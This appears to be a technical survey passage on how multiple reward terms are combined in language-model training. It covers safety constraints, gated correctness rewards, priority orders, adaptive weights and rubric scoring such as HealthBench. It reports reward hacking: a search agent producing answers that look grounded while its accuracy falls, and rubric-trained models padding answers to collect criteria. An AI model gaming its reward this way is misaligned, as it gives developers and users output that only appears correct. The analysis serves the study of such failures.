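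Raters also agreed with one another more often when they judged the attributes separately, 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

Dai and colleagues first set the goal of maximising average helpfulness R while keeping the cost C of every response at or below 0. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that this limit is hard to enforce with a neural network because it covers every response the model could give. Dai and colleagues therefore limit only the average cost. Training then maximises R − λC, raising λ while the average cost is too high and lowering it once the policy meets the limit.

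The two limits express very different preferences. A limit on every response permits no compensation, since no amount of help makes an unsafe response acceptable. A limit on the average turns out to be a weighted sum. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that the best policy under an average limit is also the best policy for the reward

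R − λC

with a single fixed λ, provided that some policy stays strictly below the limit. They call λ a shadow price for harm. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) had already reduced the search for λ to a simple convex problem. The average limit therefore has the same straight lines and unlimited compensation as the raw sum. What changes is how the developer arrives at the weight. She chooses a tolerable average level of harm, and the prompts and the starting model then determine the price.

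Limiting the average cost makes λ, the weight on harm, depend on things that shouldn't affect it. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with two responses, one with a cost of −10 and the other with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the limit even though half its responses are unsafe. If the policy that maximises helpfulness alone already meets the limit, λ is zero and harm has no weight. Adding easy, safe prompts to the training set can cause this by lowering the average cost.

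Measuring costs in log-odds makes this problem worse. Under the cost model, a cost of 5 means a 99.3% chance that a rater would call the response unsafe, and a cost of −10 means a 0.005% chance. Going from fairly safe to extremely safe barely changes the chance of harm, but it can lower the average cost enough to offset a response that is almost certainly harmful. The average chance of harm here is about 50%, so a limit on that average would reject the policy.

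Peng and colleagues call this problem safety compensation. Their remedy, RePO, penalises only positive costs:

R − λ · max(C, 0).

This utility is also additive, with a harmlessness curve that is flat on the safe side and slopes in a straight line on the unsafe side, so very safe responses can no longer offset unsafe ones. The log-sigmoid curve is a smooth version of the same shape. Training raises λ as long as violations continue, up to a maximum.

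| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 7B | None | 6.24 | 44% | 24% | |
| Alpaca 7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 91% | 51% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca 7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96% | 72% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 42% | 22% | |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% | −1.20 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% | +0.16 |

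The Llama rows are the fairer comparison, because for Alpaca the team used a Safe RLHF model that others had trained. With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average cost was far below zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses were unsafe. The trained model may not even meet the limit on average cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not guarantee how likely the model is to meet this limit, and adds a stricter limit during training and a safety test on held-out data.

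A sum can still impose a strict harmlessness limit on every response. If helpfulness scores have a finite range, subtracting more than that range from every unsafe response places all of them below every safe one. The harmlessness term then drops abruptly at the limit. A gate differs from this sum only among unsafe responses, where it gives no credit for helpfulness. The difference matters if every response the model samples for a prompt is unsafe, because the sum would then reward the most helpful of them.

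| Rule | Can helpfulness make up for harm? |
|---|---|
| Raw weighted sum | Yes, without limit and at a fixed rate |
| Log-sigmoid on both scores | Yes, but helpfulness above its reference adds little |
| Inada curve on harmlessness | Yes, without limit, at a higher rate below the threshold |
| Product of helpfulness and safety | Not for a severe violation, but yes for a borderline one |
| Limit on average cost | Yes, at a rate that depends on the other prompts |
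| RePO's penalty with a fixed λ | Yes, but extra safety below the limit earns nothing |
| Limit on every response | No |

### Comparing the rules in training

Dai and colleagues tested Safe RLHF against seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved one attribute but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. Three rounds of Safe RLHF, with new attack prompts added after the first, reduced harmful responses on the evaluation prompts from 53.1% to 2.5%. But Chittepu and colleagues proved that some fixed weight has the same best policy as the limit on average cost. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from using a weight the team didn't try or from how training proceeds while λ changes, rather than from a better account of the trade-off.

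Raising the weight on safety is also an unreliable way to give it priority. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), the methods that increased harmlessness the most typically lost a great deal of helpfulness. *LexiSafe* (2026) studied simulated control tasks rather than language models and found that weighting crashes more heavily didn't reliably reduce violations. Training that put the safety limits first and reward last stayed within those limits.

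Some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes from the training procedure. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate training update for each attribute. When the updates oppose each other, it removes the opposing part of each before adding them. When they agree, it reduces the dominance of the larger one. Starting from a 4-billion-parameter model, this method averaged 5.59 for helpfulness and 6.90 for harmlessness over three datasets, compared with 5.11 and 6.41 when the rewards were added before computing the update. Both scores were higher, so someone who values both attributes can prefer this result without weighing one against the other. The policy trained on the summed rewards had fallen short of what the model could achieve, so its losses on one attribute don't show how much must be given up to improve the other.

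*FACES* (2026) compares combination rules most directly, though on emotional-support conversations and with different attributes. It ranked the same candidate responses under four rules and examined the top quarter under each. Under a linear sum, 11 of the top responses (2.4%) were critical failures. There were none under the other three rules: a gate, a rule based on the largest shortfall, and the geometric mean. The geometric mean ranks responses exactly as a sum of logarithms does, so in this test a sum of suitably curved attribute utilities avoided critical failures as well as the gate did.

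## Correctness rewards with added terms for process and brevity

A program can often check a model's answer to a mathematics problem, the code it writes or a fact it looks up. Developers of reasoning models and agents (models that act through tools such as a search engine) therefore build rewards around a correctness score that needs no human rater. Many add terms for what the check doesn't cover, such as format, support from retrieved documents, the number of searches and length. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) say in *SAW* that the prevailing practice is to combine such terms in a weighted sum with fixed weights.

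A sum pays for each added term even when the answer is wrong. Whether that is a fault depends on the term.

| Added term | Its value when the answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Required format | Almost none, because format is mainly a means to an answer that can be read or a tool call that runs |
| Support from retrieved documents | Doubtful, because support makes an error easier to check but also easier to believe |
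| Few searches | The same as for a right answer, because every search costs time and money |
| Brevity | Some, because it saves computing and reading time |

Developers also reward format because nearly every answer may be wrong early in training, and a format score gives the model something it can improve. This reason is unrelated to the format's value, and it no longer applies once the model has learned the format.

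### A wrong answer that outscores a right one

Suppose a developer weights correctness at 1 and format, grounding (support from retrieved documents) and brevity at 0.5 each. A gate multiplies the three added terms by correctness, so they count only when the answer is right. The scores in this example are invented and range from 0 to 1.

| Response | Correctness | Format | Grounding | Brevity | Sum | Sum, correctness weight 2 | Gate |
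|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong but tidy | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0 |
| Right but untidy | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 1.30 |
| Right and tidy | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.40 | 3.40 | 2.40 |
| Wrong and untidy | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |

The sum ranks the wrong but tidy response above the correct but untidy one. Either the gate or doubling the weight on correctness fixes this, and the larger weight would be enough for best-of-n selection.

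A large weight on correctness may not be enough in training. A common method called GRPO samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If every response to a hard question is wrong, the rewards differ only because of tidiness. Two tidy and two untidy wrong answers then get adjusted rewards of +1 and −1, the same as two right and two wrong answers that are equally tidy. The weight on correctness has no effect in this case, whatever its size, and the model learns from that question only to be tidier. With a gate that rewards tidiness only in correct answers, all four rewards are zero and the question has no effect on the model.

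### A search agent with a five-term reward

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book subtitled *What Broke & Why*, describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer factual questions with a search tool. The original reward was

F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions.

F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the reference answer. Grounding compares the answer's words with the retrieved passages. Cost depends on the number of tool calls and turns, and redundancy depends on how similar the queries are. The last term penalises malformed calls. These terms count a repeated query twice, because it raises both cost and redundancy.

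At step 500 of training, about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference. By step 1,000, the training score had reached about 0.50 and grounding about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, training collapsed, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma writes that the agent had learned to search a lot and to produce answers that looked grounded. The log supports only the second claim, because by step 1,000 the agent was making about one search per question. An agent that searches once and copies words from the retrieved passage incurs only a small search penalty and scores well on grounding, even if the passage doesn't contain the answer.

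Verma blames the form of the reward rather than its weights, and changed it to

F1 + g(F1) × (w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × invalid actions),

where g(F1) = F1 / (1 + exp(−F1)). The multiplier g is 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. Verma prefers this smooth gate to an on-off switch partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason doesn't apply to GRPO, which treats the reward as a number attached to a finished response and never differentiates it. Verma's other reason is sounder: a nearly right answer still earns something for good grounding.

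The gate also removes the penalties when an answer is completely wrong. Such an answer now earns zero whether the agent made one search or twelve, even though the developer pays for each search.

According to Verma, the reward hacking stopped after this change. The book's ablations, which remove one part of the design at a time, support a weaker conclusion. An agent trained on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600 and flooded the search tool with useless queries, so the added terms helped. An agent trained on the ungated sum did not collapse, but its performance declined. Verma concludes from these runs that the gate improves training rather than preventing collapse.

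The worst of the four variants replaced the changing gate with a constant one. If the gate was literally constant, the reward was again a weighted sum, with smaller weights on the added terms. Two weighted sums would then have given different results, which suggests that the weights affected performance as well as the form of the reward. Separate tests of the cost and redundancy terms were unfinished, and the test without grounding ran out of memory.

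It is unclear how much accuracy the gate added, because the best agent also used Clip-Cov, a technique that limits certain updates to keep the model's outputs varied. In a comparison on six question sets, Verma's agent averaged 28.2% and Search-R1, a published 3-billion-parameter agent, averaged 33.9%, though Verma's agent did better on two of the sets. Two later evaluations of the best version, each with 500 questions per set, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma hasn't resolved this discrepancy, which is larger than the fall in accuracy that revealed the original problem.

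### Paying for brevity only in correct answers

Jang, Campos and Qi (2026), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, put the objectives for a mathematical reasoning model in order: correctness, then quality of reasoning, then conciseness. Correctness is 0 or 1, and another language model judges the reasoning. The conciseness score of a response with L tokens (words or pieces of words) is

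S = 1 − 0.5 × L / (16,384 + L).

It falls from 1 for an empty response to about 0.67 at the model's limit of roughly 32,000 tokens.

The team first trained specialists from a 30-billion-parameter model. The conciseness specialist's reward was correctness × S, so wrong answers received no reward, however short they were. Its accuracy stayed at the starting model's 71.1% while its answers became shorter.

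The method then distills the specialists into a fresh copy of the starting model by training it to match their probabilities for each next token. The copy writes eight responses to a problem, and the method checks each response against the objectives in order. If the answer is wrong, or if it is right but the reasoning scores below the group's average, the method trains the copy to match the reasoning specialist. It uses the conciseness specialist only when a response passes both checks and is less concise than average. If a response passes every check, the method makes no correction. When a lower-priority specialist's correction conflicts with a higher-priority specialist's, the method removes the conflicting part.

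Jang and colleagues tested the result on three mathematics competitions, with 50 attempts per problem. They compared it with three alternatives: GDPO, which rescales each reward separately; training on a gated sum; and averaging the specialists' parameters.

| Method | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, weights 1:1:1 | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
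| GDPO, weights 5:1:1 | 0.607 | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| GDPO, weights 25:1:1 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gated sum, weights 1:1:1 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Averaged specialists, 2:1 | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| Priority order | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

Equal-weight GDPO cut the average response from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points. Training also lowered the equally weighted sum of the model's three raw scores on the test problems, from 2.21 to 2.08, so the accuracy loss is not clear evidence against equal weights. The 25:1:1 run also ended with a lower total than the starting model under its own weights.

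Rescaling can explain this. Suppose half the responses to a problem are right and, separately, half are 12,000 tokens long and the other half 20,000. The shorter responses score only 0.06 higher on conciseness. But GDPO divides each score by its standard deviation in the group, so cutting 8,000 tokens counts as much as turning a wrong answer into a right one. In the raw sum, correcting the answer would count about sixteen times as much as cutting the tokens. The comparison doesn't include training on a raw, ungated sum, so it can't show whether such a sum would have lost accuracy too.

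The gated sum improved all three scores over the starting model. The priority method scored 1.1 points higher than the gated sum on accuracy and 3.2 points higher on reasoning quality. The lead in accuracy is modest, because accuracy ranged from 74.1% to 75.1% across three runs of the priority method, and each competing method had only one run.

In a longer version with five objectives and four specialists, the priority method raised accuracy to 0.748 and the correctness of the reasoning from 0.755 to 0.805. The scores for verifying answers and avoiding dead ends fell slightly below the starting model's. Jang and colleagues accept these losses because both objectives have lower priority.

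### What a gate and a strict order give up

A gate makes the value of tidiness depend on correctness, so the gated reward isn't an additive utility. In the invented example, tidiness adds 1.10 to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one. Representing this requires a joint term for correctness and tidiness, as in the generalised additive model.

Even with a gate, tidiness can still compensate for lower accuracy across many questions. For example, two policies might produce the responses in the earlier table, with one right 60% of the time and always untidy, and the other right 50% of the time and always tidy.

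| Rule | 60% right, untidy | 50% right, tidy |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| Sum, correctness weight 2 | 1.50 | 2.40 |
| Gate | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| Strict priority for accuracy | preferred | |

Under the gate, the tidy policy would still earn the higher reward until its accuracy fell below 33%. Smaller bonuses can offset only a smaller loss of accuracy. If the added terms could contribute at most 0.1 in total, they could never offset a fall in accuracy from 60% to less than about 55%.

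A strict priority order allows no such exchange. A large enough weight on correctness can reproduce the order among single responses scored 0 or 1, but no weight can reproduce it among the average scores of policies, as with absolute priority for safety. Strict priority between averages is therefore incompatible with expected utility, not just with addition. It is also an extreme preference, because a developer who held it would refuse to halve the length of every answer if that meant losing one correct answer in a million.

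A strict order also leaves the lower objectives with little training. If 70% of responses are right and half of those have above-average reasoning, only 35% reach the conciseness check. Each further objective reduces the share. Jang and colleagues call this starvation and suggest guaranteeing each specialist a minimum share of the responses.

A gate has a related problem when right answers are rare. Verma warns that if F1 is near zero on almost every response, the added terms can't guide the agent. The remedies are to train on worked examples first, give partial credit, or begin with easier questions.

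The developer could also gate only the terms that lose their value in wrong answers and leave real costs outside:

reward = correctness × (1 + bonus for grounding) − cost of searches and tokens.

This comes closer to what most developers probably want, but it is risky in training. When the model always gets a question wrong, an immediate guess is penalized least. Guessing is right if the question is hopeless, but it may stop the model from exploring a question it could have learned to solve.

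### Two rewards for the same length

Some reward sets contain a conflict by definition. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained models to follow instructions with a reward for satisfying the stated constraints and two others:

helpfulness = min(words / 150, 1)

conciseness = 1 if the response is shorter than the average training response so far, and 0 otherwise.

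They chose word count because earlier research had found that most reward gains in training for helpfulness came from longer responses. They also note that one of the two rewards encourages longer responses and the other encourages shorter ones.

Both rewards score one attribute, length, so the set is redundant. If the running average is 100 words, a 99-word response earns 0.66 for its length and 1 for being below the average, a total of 1.66, while a 150-word response earns 1. The best length is then just under the average, which falls as the model adapts. If the average is 200 words, the rewards don't conflict, because any response from 150 to 199 words earns the maximum on both. A single curve that peaks at the length the developer wants would express the preference without a target that shifts with the average.

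The conciseness score is also hard to compare between runs, because it measures length against each run's own history. When Lu and Jiang raised the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.55 and lowered the other weights, the helpfulness score rose from 0.715 to 0.993 and conciseness from 0.904 to 0.957, while the score for following the user's constraints fell from 0.693 to 0.612.

More generally, Lu and Jiang found that the rewards that were easiest to raise improved while the main task often suffered. They call this cross-objective interference, and count it when one score falls clearly from its peak while another improves. On mathematics problems they tried ten ways of combining accuracy, clarity and conciseness on each of three small models. Interference occurred in 19 of the 30 runs, and accuracy was the loser every time. Plain sums with equal weights had similar effects elsewhere:

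| Task | Score that fell | Change in response length |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programs passing their tests: 0.565 to 0.424 | 73 to 19 tokens |
| Summarising news | Coverage of the reference summary: 0.241 to 0.054 | 44 to about 4 tokens |

The summaries' "faithfulness" score rose during the same run because it measures how much of a summary's wording appears in the reference, and a summary of four well-chosen words can score highly.

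To check whether the added rewards caused the loss of accuracy, Lu and Jiang trained one of the mathematics models on accuracy alone. It reached 53.5% accuracy, compared with 35.9% when trained on the sum of all three rewards. Its clarity score rose to 0.89 without any reward for clarity, and its responses shortened from 989 tokens to 505, compared with 113 under all three rewards. The clarity check tests for a boxed answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as list items or the words "first" and "then", so a wrong answer can pass it. None of the ten methods made clarity or conciseness conditional on accuracy.

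Lu and Jiang also derive a rule for when a reward rises. After a small training step of size η, the average of reward r changes by approximately

η × Cov(r, total) = η × (λ₁Cov(r, r₁) + … + λₙCov(r, rₙ)),

where the covariances are taken among responses to the same prompt and then averaged over prompts, and the λs are the weights. Suppose one response in ten is right, half of all responses count as concise, and none of the right ones do. The covariance of accuracy with itself is 0.09, and its covariance with conciseness is −0.05. With weights of 1 and 1, accuracy rises, since 0.09 − 0.05 is positive. If the developer doubles the weight on conciseness, the result is −0.01 and accuracy falls.

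The rule describes a single step and doesn't explain every decline. In the mathematics runs with the plain sum, accuracy covaried negatively with the total on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet accuracy fell from 50% to 36%. The outcome also depended heavily on the model. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, only the plain sum caused interference, while on two older Qwen models nearly every method did. The rewards were the same, so these losses don't measure how much accuracy anyone should be willing to give up for brevity.

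### Weights that follow the training run

Several methods respond to such losses by changing the weights during training. Lu and Jiang's method, COVER, raises a reward's weight whenever its covariance with the training signal falls below a target. In its most successful mathematics setting, accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74%. Final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. The 74% reflects how hard it was to improve accuracy on that model, so a different model would have produced a different figure.

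Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* that their main method assumes no human preferences. For each reward, they compute a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that reward fastest. They increase a reward's weight when its gradient is large and points in a similar direction to the others. The weights started equal, but the weight on conciseness soon dropped to about 0.2 because the model learned to be concise quickly, while the weight on accuracy kept growing.

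With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter model, their method averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens, against 83.0% with 861 tokens for fixed equal weights. It also scored higher on clarity, the third objective. On two other models, shortening the responses consistently reduced accuracy, and the method helped little. Someone then has to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity, and gradients provide no basis for that decision.

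Lu and colleagues also offer a version that keeps the developer's weights and multiplies the whole reward by a common factor, which is larger when the latest model improves on the best combinations of scores found so far. This preserves the exchange rates between objectives. But standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any common factor, so the gains reported with GRPO may come from chance or implementation details.

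SAW, a method from He and colleagues, sets each reward's weight in proportion to its coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). This is meant to shift training towards rewards that still vary and away from those the model has nearly mastered. GDPO instead amplifies differences on a nearly mastered reward. In one of their examples, it enlarges meaningless differences of ±0.05 to ±1.41, almost as large as the real differences on another reward. Adding SAW to GRPO or GDPO raised accuracy on a tool-calling benchmark by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points and lengthened each training step by less than 3%.

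Verma tried four versions of normalising the five search rewards separately, and none beat the gated sum. Verma attributes this to correlation between the rewards, but one version crashed and another ran out of memory. Verma judged that the other terms had diluted the F1 signal in the version that ran longest.

SAW's weights can't represent preferences, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. If a model is right 90% of the time and correctness is scored 0 or 1, the coefficient of variation is 0.33. Scoring it 1 or 2 instead lowers the coefficient to 0.16, although nobody's preferences have changed. He and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and let developers set fixed priority weights, which are multiplied by SAW's. Suppose a developer gives correctness twice the priority of format, with both scored 0 or 1, and the model is right 90% of the time but follows the format half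 the time. Format's coefficient of variation is 1, so a point of format counts one and a half times as much as a point of correctness.

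## Rubric rewards: many weighted criteria written for each prompt

Many developers use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt with points attached to each, to score responses that a program can't check as it would the answer to a mathematics problem. Advice to a parent whose baby has a fever is one example. A fixed list such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity doesn't specify what that advice should contain, but a rubric can. A language model judges whether each criterion is met, and the reward is the points earned divided by the most points possible. Each criterion is an attribute with two levels, so the reward is a weighted sum over an attribute set that changes with every prompt.

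### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test medical advice, and researchers have since trained models on its rubrics too. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to its 5,000 conversations. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, put the number of criteria at 48,000. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. A negative criterion describes a fault, so an answer loses points by meeting it. If sᵢ is 1 when the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, then

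score = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (sum of the positive weights),

and a negative result counts as zero.

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) apply one of the rubrics to their own medical assistant in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*. In the prompt, a clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia has a large joint bleed that clotting factor hasn't stopped, and that the patient's blood pressure is falling.

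| Criterion | Points | Assistant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | Not met: 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Met: −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Met: +7 |
| Recommends factor replacement with a specific dose | +8 | Not met: 0 |
| Total | 25 possible | −3, so the score is 0 |

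The first two criteria together form a three-level scale, although they seem to count one omission twice. Advice to call for help earns 10 points if it comes early and 0 if it comes late, and leaving it out loses 10. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calls a criterion redundant if removing it would change only the points and not what the rubric evaluates. Removing the penalty would give late advice the same score as no advice, so the pair passes this test. A physician could still object to the spacing, which treats the improvement from late to early advice as equal to the improvement from no advice to late advice.

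The last criterion has a more serious fault. As worded, it awards its 8 points for any specific dose, but a specific dose is valuable only if it is right, and a wrong dose may be worse than none.

The floor at zero also makes the criteria interact. In an answer that never mentions emergency help, adding fluids raises the total from −10 to −3 and leaves the score at 0. Adding a dose as well brings the total to 5 and the score to 0.2. In an answer that calls for help at once, fluids always add 0.28 and a dose always adds 0.32. This interaction is a side effect of keeping scores between 0 and 1 and probably doesn't reflect anyone's considered preference.

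Dividing by the maximum makes a point worth 0.04 in this rubric and 0.1 in a 10-point rubric for a routine blood-pressure note, so the note counts as much as the emergency in an average over prompts. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival medical benchmark, also criticizes HealthBench for not giving a transparent reason for weighting one element above another.

### What adding yes/no criteria assumes

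Yes/no criteria avoid two of the usual problems with weighted sums. A function of two levels is always a straight line, so there is no curve to get wrong. The weight is simply the value of meeting the criterion, so nobody has to guess what range it refers to. What remains is the requirement that this value stay the same whatever else the answer does. For two criteria,

u(1, 1) − u(0, 1) = u(1, 0) − u(0, 0).

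The left side is the value of meeting the first criterion when the answer also meets the second, and the right side is its value when the answer doesn't meet the second. Ten criteria have 45 pairs to check.

Even a ranking of single answers is harder to justify with yes/no criteria than with finer scales, because Debreu's theorem relies on small adjustments that yes/no criteria don't allow. In 1959 Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg constructed a ranking over five yes/no items that satisfies preferential independence throughout, yet no set of weights can reproduce it.

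### Overlap and dependence in one rubric

Gunjal and colleagues had language models write rubrics, averaging 7.5 criteria each, for about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts. One prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full requirement of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends about 150, because rapid correction is risky. The table shows the scores of two invented answers, using the weights from training. Answer A explains everything and then recommends 500 mEq. Answer B is only "about 150 mEq over four hours".

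| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula for the full requirement | 1.0 | met | |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 0.7 | met | |
| Shows the steps leading to 780, then adjusts for safety | 0.7 | met | |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | met | |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | met | |
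| Avoids giving the full amount without mentioning the risk | 0.9 | met | met |
| Score | 5.3 possible | 0.81 | 0.36 |

Answer A scores more than twice as much as B while recommending over three times the reference dose. This is partly because the criteria for the formula, the steps and the patient's data overlap, rewarding much the same arithmetic. Together they have a weight of 2.4, against 1.0 for the dose the user asked about. But merging them into one criterion with a weight of 1.0 would still leave A ahead, at 0.74 to 0.49. The larger problem is that the rubric rewards the working even when it ends in a dangerous dose, which leaves it with little value. A gate on the dose would fix this. If the rubric only had to rank these two answers, a weight above 3.4 on the dose would also work.

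Such dependence is common. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a small language model to find criteria that deserve credit, or a penalty, only if the answer meets another criterion. For example, concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause depends on recognising that the patient's potassium is normal. The model found at least one such link in 92% of HealthBench's rubrics, and an average of almost 11 per rubric. Two people checked 180 links from three benchmarks and accepted 92% of them. These links show that criteria are logically related, but they don't measure how much value the dependent criterion loses when the other is unmet.

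### A sum against one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, the judge marks each criterion separately and a formula adds the weights. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with each version and tested it on HealthBench and on multiple-choice science questions. The implicit version did best overall. On HealthBench, the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on ratings from a judge that saw no rubric. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than tailoring the rubric to each prompt.

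The result shows that a developer can drop the explicit sum without losing performance. It is much weaker evidence about additivity, because several other things also changed. A judge giving an overall rating can mark an answer down for a fault the rubric doesn't list, which makes the attribute set more complete as well as changing how the parts combine. The explicit sum also used four hand-picked weights, and better weights might have made it perform as well as the overall rating. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. The judge may also do something close to adding when it forms its rating.

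HealthBench's score is also a weighted sum, apart from its floor, so if anything the test favoured the explicit version. To test additivity alone, researchers could collect yes/no verdicts on many answers, have physicians choose between those answers, and check whether products of verdicts improve predictions of the physicians' choices.

### Combining the same criteria differently

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to such a test by keeping the criteria's wording and changing how the criteria are combined. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics and measures coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on, which were not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

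| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, with credit only if a whole group holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |

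Training on the sum raised coverage but halved appropriateness. When asked about a baby with a fever, the resulting model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. The model trained on rewritten groups wrote about half as much and met both. Two judges, given no rubric, preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the sum, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

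The sum encourages padding because each criterion adds its full weight whether or not the others are met. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to name a relevant item without discussing it, the reward rose by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. In a group, meeting a criterion raises the expected reward by the group's weight multiplied by the probability that all the others are met. If a model meets the other two criteria in a group 90% and 20% of the time, and these events are independent, meeting the third adds 18% of the group's weight.

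Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that summing the criteria caused part of the loss. Strict conjunction may not be the best replacement for summing, since groups with partial credit did about as well, at 36.3. In science, regrouping alone did less. Grouping the original criteria or rewriting them individually recovered at most 3.2 points, while grouping and rewriting them together recovered 7.5.

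Lv and colleagues keep the sum but discount any criterion whose prerequisite looks unmet. Suppose the judge gives a criterion a probability of 0.9 and its prerequisite 0.3. With a strong link, the criterion then counts as

0.9 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40.

They compared this with a plain sum and with a hard gate on three benchmarks covering medicine, writing and law:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
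|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Discount for unmet prerequisites | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate's poor result is weak evidence against gates. When people had confirmed that an answer met the prerequisite, the gate should have kept nearly all of the dependent criterion's credit, but it kept only 23%. Gating by correctness works better when a program checks correctness, because the gate then rarely withholds credit by mistake.

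HealthBench's score gives full credit for each criterion met, yet training with the discount raised that score. That gain must come from easier learning or from less damage by judge errors, so it doesn't show that the discounted reward fits anyone's preferences better. In a blind comparison, which is more relevant to preferences, people chose the discount-trained model's answer in 73% of the pairs that weren't ties.

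Lv and colleagues also tried keeping the sum unchanged and writing each prerequisite into the criterion that depends on it. This raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, more than half of the discount's gain. Decision analysts often do something similar, restructuring attributes to remove a dependence before they give up an additive model.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) combines two kinds of average in one reward. The model splits a sentence into subclaims that a fact-checker can verify one by one. A judge marks each subclaim against weighted yes/no criteria, such as whether it names the people and things it refers to, and the weighted average is the subclaim's score. The reward takes the geometric mean of these scores across subclaims. If three subclaims score 1 and a fourth scores 0.1, the ordinary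 mean is 0.78 and the geometric mean is 0.56. If the fourth scores 0, the geometric mean is 0.

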